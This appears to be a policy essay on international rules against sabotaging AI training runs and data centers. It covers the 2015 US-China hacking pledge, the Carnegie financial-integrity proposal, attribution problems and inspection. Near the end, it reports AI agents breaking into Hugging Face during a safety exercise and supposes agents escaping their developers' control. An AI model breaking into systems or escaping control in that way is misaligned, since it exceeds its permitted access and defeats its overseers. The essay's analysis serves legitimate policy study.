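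A declassified legal memo would be better evidence than a count of attacks. A count would not be enough because attacks may increase under any rule as training clusters become more valuable, and the best-hidden ones would be missing. A memo would strongly support the legitimation argument if it showed that a government's lawyers had approved an operation because the target fell outside norm (f), and it would support the opposite view if they had rejected one because of the norm.

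The limited evidence so far weakly suggests that norm (f) encourages restraint. Diplomats who quote it tend to describe it as broader than it is, and no government is known to have used one of its gaps to excuse sabotage. But no state is publicly known to have digitally sabotaged an AI training cluster, so governments have had little reason to use that excuse.

Researchers could test this now with a survey experiment, a method they have already used to study attitudes to nuclear weapons. They might give officials from several countries an identical account of a plan to corrupt a rival's training run. Some would read that no rule existed, some would read norm (f), and the rest would read a rule that protected only data centers serving the public. If the officials who read the narrow rule were the most willing to approve the plan, the legitimation argument would have its first direct support.

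## What would a rule against sabotaging AI data centers need?

A rule against sabotaging AI data centers would have to cover the quiet corruption of a private training run, which norm (f) probably misses. Covering it is mostly a matter of wording. The rule would also need a way to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure, a much harder problem that no wording can fully solve.

Drafters could learn from two earlier attempts. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. In 2017 three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, proposed a rule against tampering with financial data.

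### The 2015 pledge

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that their governments would not use hacking to steal intellectual property to benefit their own companies, or knowingly help others do so. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), they also promised to respond to each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, review those responses twice a year, and set up a hotline for disputes over those responses.

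Chinese intrusions fell sharply, or at least fewer came to light. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, covered 72 groups that the company thought worked from China or in China's interests. It counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years and reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

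FireEye gave the pledge less credit, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It pointed to Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure such as the indictment of five Chinese officers.

The monthly figures are consistent with both views, and they don't show whether the pledge or the threat of sanctions reduced the break-ins. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that FireEye's chart shows more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014 and 40 in July 2015. Lawfare read the chart as showing fewer than ten a month from that fall on. (An intruder who stayed for six months counts six times.) So the decline was fastest in the summer of 2015, when Washington was threatening sanctions, Xi was preparing to visit and the two governments were negotiating the pledge.

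The theft never stopped completely. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks after the pledge, though in several cases it didn't see them take any data. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was violating the agreement but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, the South China Morning Post reported.

*A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, offers two explanations for the renewed theft. Beijing may always have meant to continue, and used the pause to move the work from easily detected military hackers to more skillful ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have decided it had little to gain from the pledge once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured drop in theft was only a drop in detection.

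The pledge shows that two rivals can agree on a rule quickly, without the consent of every state in the Global Mechanism. Theft was so common that FireEye could count it every month, but known digital sabotage of data centers is so rare that nobody could tell whether a pledge against it had worked.

### The Carnegie proposal

*Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer, Levite and Perkovich, 2017) proposes that the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopt a rule like norm (f) but stricter. The rule would forbid states to carry out or knowingly support anything that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms," wherever the data are. It would cover even acts that are not already unlawful, and it would apply in war as well as in peace.

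They chose integrity, meaning that data are complete and correct, because they thought corrupted data could do more harm than stolen data and would be harder to fix than an outage. Similarly, an error that goes unnoticed for weeks in a training run wastes far more time than a shutdown.

Their argument also relies on shared interests, which are weaker in AI. False records at one large bank could start a panic that reaches the attacker's own economy. States had also already shown restraint in finance, as when the United States reportedly chose not to attack Saddam Hussein's financial systems. Sabotaging a training run mostly hurts the rival, which is the attacker's aim. Governments might still want to prevent corrupted models from being sold abroad or behaving dangerously, but whoever made fast16 evidently saw false computer results as an opportunity.

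### Which sites and which harms?

The simplest rule would cover every AI data center. An attacker could not claim to have misjudged what a building was for, and a site would not lose protection if it switched overnight from customer service to training. Maurer and colleagues likewise refused to limit their rule to some financial institutions, because they wanted many states to accept it. But for AI, full coverage might discourage states from accepting the rule, because it would protect their enemies' military systems.

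A narrower rule could cover only the sites that run finished models for the public. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2025) distinguishes these from training sites, which American companies increasingly build in remote areas near power plants. A rule this narrow would be easier to negotiate, but it would leave out the training clusters that a rival most wants to sabotage. Governments could instead register the sites they want protected. That would settle arguments about which sites the rule covers, but it would give saboteurs a list of targets.

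Drafters would also have to decide whether the rule covers infrastructure outside the data center, because disabling an off-site substation can also stop the training. Maurer and colleagues left energy and telecommunications out of their proposal, although banks depend on both, because agreements would be harder to reach. An AI rule could likewise exclude the substation and leave it to norm (f).

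The Carnegie wording is easy to adapt to AI. States would promise not to tamper with training data, code or model weights, wherever the developer keeps them. This would protect backups abroad and avoid the argument over whether a corrupted file counts as damaged. But developers collect much of their training data from the public internet, so a government that publishes misleading web pages also changes what models learn. Limiting the rule to data in the developer's own systems would keep it from covering propaganda, but would also permit deliberate poisoning of public data.

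A rule that copied the Carnegie wording exactly would also permit an attacker to switch the computers off. That gap may be tolerable for training runs, which engineers can usually restart, but not for a site that serves hospitals. There, the rule would need to cover outages or rely on norm (f).

### Spying and hidden access

No major power is likely to sign a rule that bans spying on AI projects. The 2015 pledge avoided this problem by prohibiting only theft for commercial advantage. Permitting espionage might help, because a government that can see what its rival is building has less reason to attack out of fear. But stolen secrets also help saboteurs, who need to know how a training run works before they can corrupt it without being noticed.

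A compromise would be to ban implants that can change or delete files and allow those that only copy them. Investigators could then judge an implant by its code. In practice, an intruder with an administrator's password can usually do both, and the Volt Typhoon hackers relied mostly on stolen passwords and ordinary tools. A ban on all hidden access would be easier to apply, but it would also rule out most spying. (Not quite all of it. Lee describes spies who work out what a processor is doing from the sounds it makes.)

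### Exceptions and dangerous projects

The 2015 pledge prohibited only theft for a commercial purpose. Segal and Laskai point out that hacking a defense contractor, or a company whose products have both civilian and military uses, might not violate it, because the hackers could claim a security motive. FireEye had the same difficulty with stolen navigation technology. Almost any advanced AI model has both civilian and military uses, so a national security exception would leave little for the rule to prohibit. Defining a breach by what the intruder did to the data would be safer.

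Governments will not give up self-defense, but they can give up a particular method, as most have with chemical weapons. A ban on sabotaging AI data centers, without exceptions, would stop attackers from relying on a doubtful legal theory. Armies might find it absurd, because they could bomb a data center where an enemy trains military AI but not alter the data inside. The ban still has some merit, because a corrupted military model might select civilians as targets.

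A strict ban could also protect a dangerous project, which is why supporters of MAIM would object to one. A protected site might be training a system that may escape its developers' control or give one government a decisive weapon. Rivals who obeyed the ban could not sabotage the project, and the developer, knowing this, could work faster.

A ban would take a real option away from governments, but they would lose less than it seems. They could still use sanctions and export controls, and much of the sabotage in question is already unlawful. An exception for dangerous projects would not help much, because somebody has to decide which projects are dangerous. If attackers decided, they would call any project they wanted to attack dangerous. If the Security Council decided, the United States and China could veto any finding against their own projects. It may be better to protect only sites that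 accept inspection, so that rivals have some way to learn what they are being asked not to attack.

### How would anyone show a breach?

Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which makes even good evidence of sabotage weaker than it looks. Suppose that saboteurs cause 5 percent of serious failures. Engineers find an unexplained change in the training data, a clue that appears in 80 percent of sabotaged runs and 10 percent of innocent failures. The probability of sabotage is then

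0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

These numbers are invented, but as long as sabotage is rare, engineers will need evidence that almost never appears in accidental failures, such as malware written for their own software.

Even finding the malware is not enough to identify who was behind it. FireEye says it never finds a "smoking gun" and instead combines many clues, including the hackers' tools, working hours, language settings and choice of victims. Hackers can fake some of these. Tracing an attack to China would not prove that the government ordered it, because Chinese hackers include contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers. Motive is an especially weak clue in AI, because every competitor gains when a rival's training run fails.

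AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, make attribution harder still. They can work at any hour, so the timing of an attack gives less evidence of where the people behind it are, and an agent that runs on an American model may be working for someone in any country. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, agents using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026, although no state had intended any damage.

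A rule against intentional sabotage would not cover damage that an AI agent causes by accident. If a private company loses control of an agent, the agent's acts generally do not count as a state's. If an intelligence agency sends one to copy files and the agent deletes them instead, the state may be legally responsible but can still say it intended no damage. Drafters could close this gap by leaving out the word "intentionally," but governments might then be less willing to admit to accidents.

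A duty to help avoids some of these problems. Under the Carnegie proposal, a state would have to respond promptly when another asked it to stop tampering from its territory or by its citizens. The victim would need to show where the tampering came from, but not who ordered it, and refusing to help would itself be a breach. The duty would also suit runaway agents, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. But a guilty government could pretend to help and hand over false records. The victim would also have to describe its systems to a suspected rival, and Iran's silence about Stuxnet suggests that victims may be reluctant to do so.

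### A faulty training run under three rules

Suppose an American company finishes a 90-day training run, and the model is much worse than its engineers had predicted from small trial runs. They find that some of the data changed on day 20. The company blames China, which denies it. The table shows whether there would be a breach under each of three possible rules, depending on what really happened.

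| What happened | Full ban | Ban limited to public services | Ban tied to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese intelligence altered the data | Breach | No breach | Breach, if the site had accepted inspection |
| One of the company's engineers made a mistake | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| A Chinese company's AI agent altered the data without orders | No breach, unless China refuses a duty to help | No breach | Same as the full ban, if the site had accepted inspection |

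Under a full ban, the answer depends on facts the company may be unable to establish. The ban gives the company grounds to complain and the American government grounds to ask for help. It may also encourage false accusations, because a company that has wasted a lot of money would rather blame foreign hackers than its own engineers.

A ban limited to public services does not cover this case, because the unfinished model served nobody. The two governments therefore avoid a quarrel over what may have been a software bug. But the company could not complain under the rule even if China admitted sabotage, and China could cite the rule as a sign that training runs are acceptable targets.

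Inspection would help establish the facts. Inspectors might store digital fingerprints of the training data every week. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Without reading the data, inspectors could then confirm roughly when it changed and that the company had not invented the change afterward. The fingerprints alone would not show whether a spy or a careless engineer was responsible. With wider access, inspectors might also tell China whether the site was doing the kind of work China feared.

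A serious drawback of inspection is that inspectors could leak trade secrets or details that help an attacker. Abbasi made a similar complaint about the IAEA's reports on Natanz. Rivals might also treat every uninspected site as a legitimate target, so the rule should specify that refusing inspection does not make sabotage lawful. An inspected ban is the best of the three in principle, since it deals with both proof and dangerous projects, but it would be the hardest to negotiate. A more realistic start would be a promise between the United States and China not to tamper with each other's training data, code and weights, and a duty to answer requests for help.

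### The US-China channel

The two governments could discuss such a promise in the dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI that they agreed to hold during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's account, in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), both report these agreements.

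Neither account mentions sabotage of AI data centers, and later public statements don't indicate that the talks have covered it. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. In November he said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and allow prompt warnings of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

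On November 20, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement might require a person to approve a large act of digital sabotage, but it would not forbid such sabotage.

Officials may have discussed sabotage in private, though this is less likely because the first AI dialogue took place within trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, and the next round is due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

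The channel's basic terms are also unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Other experts interviewed by VOA discussed accidents and deliberate attacks that use AI, but an attack on an AI data center could be carried out without AI.

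If the channel covered the faulty training run, American officials could ask about suspicious traffic on the day they noticed it, and China could say that an agent had escaped from one of its companies. A quick admission could prevent a crisis, though a denial would prove little. The 2015 hotline came with a promise and regular reviews, but the 2026 channel has no published promise about sabotage.
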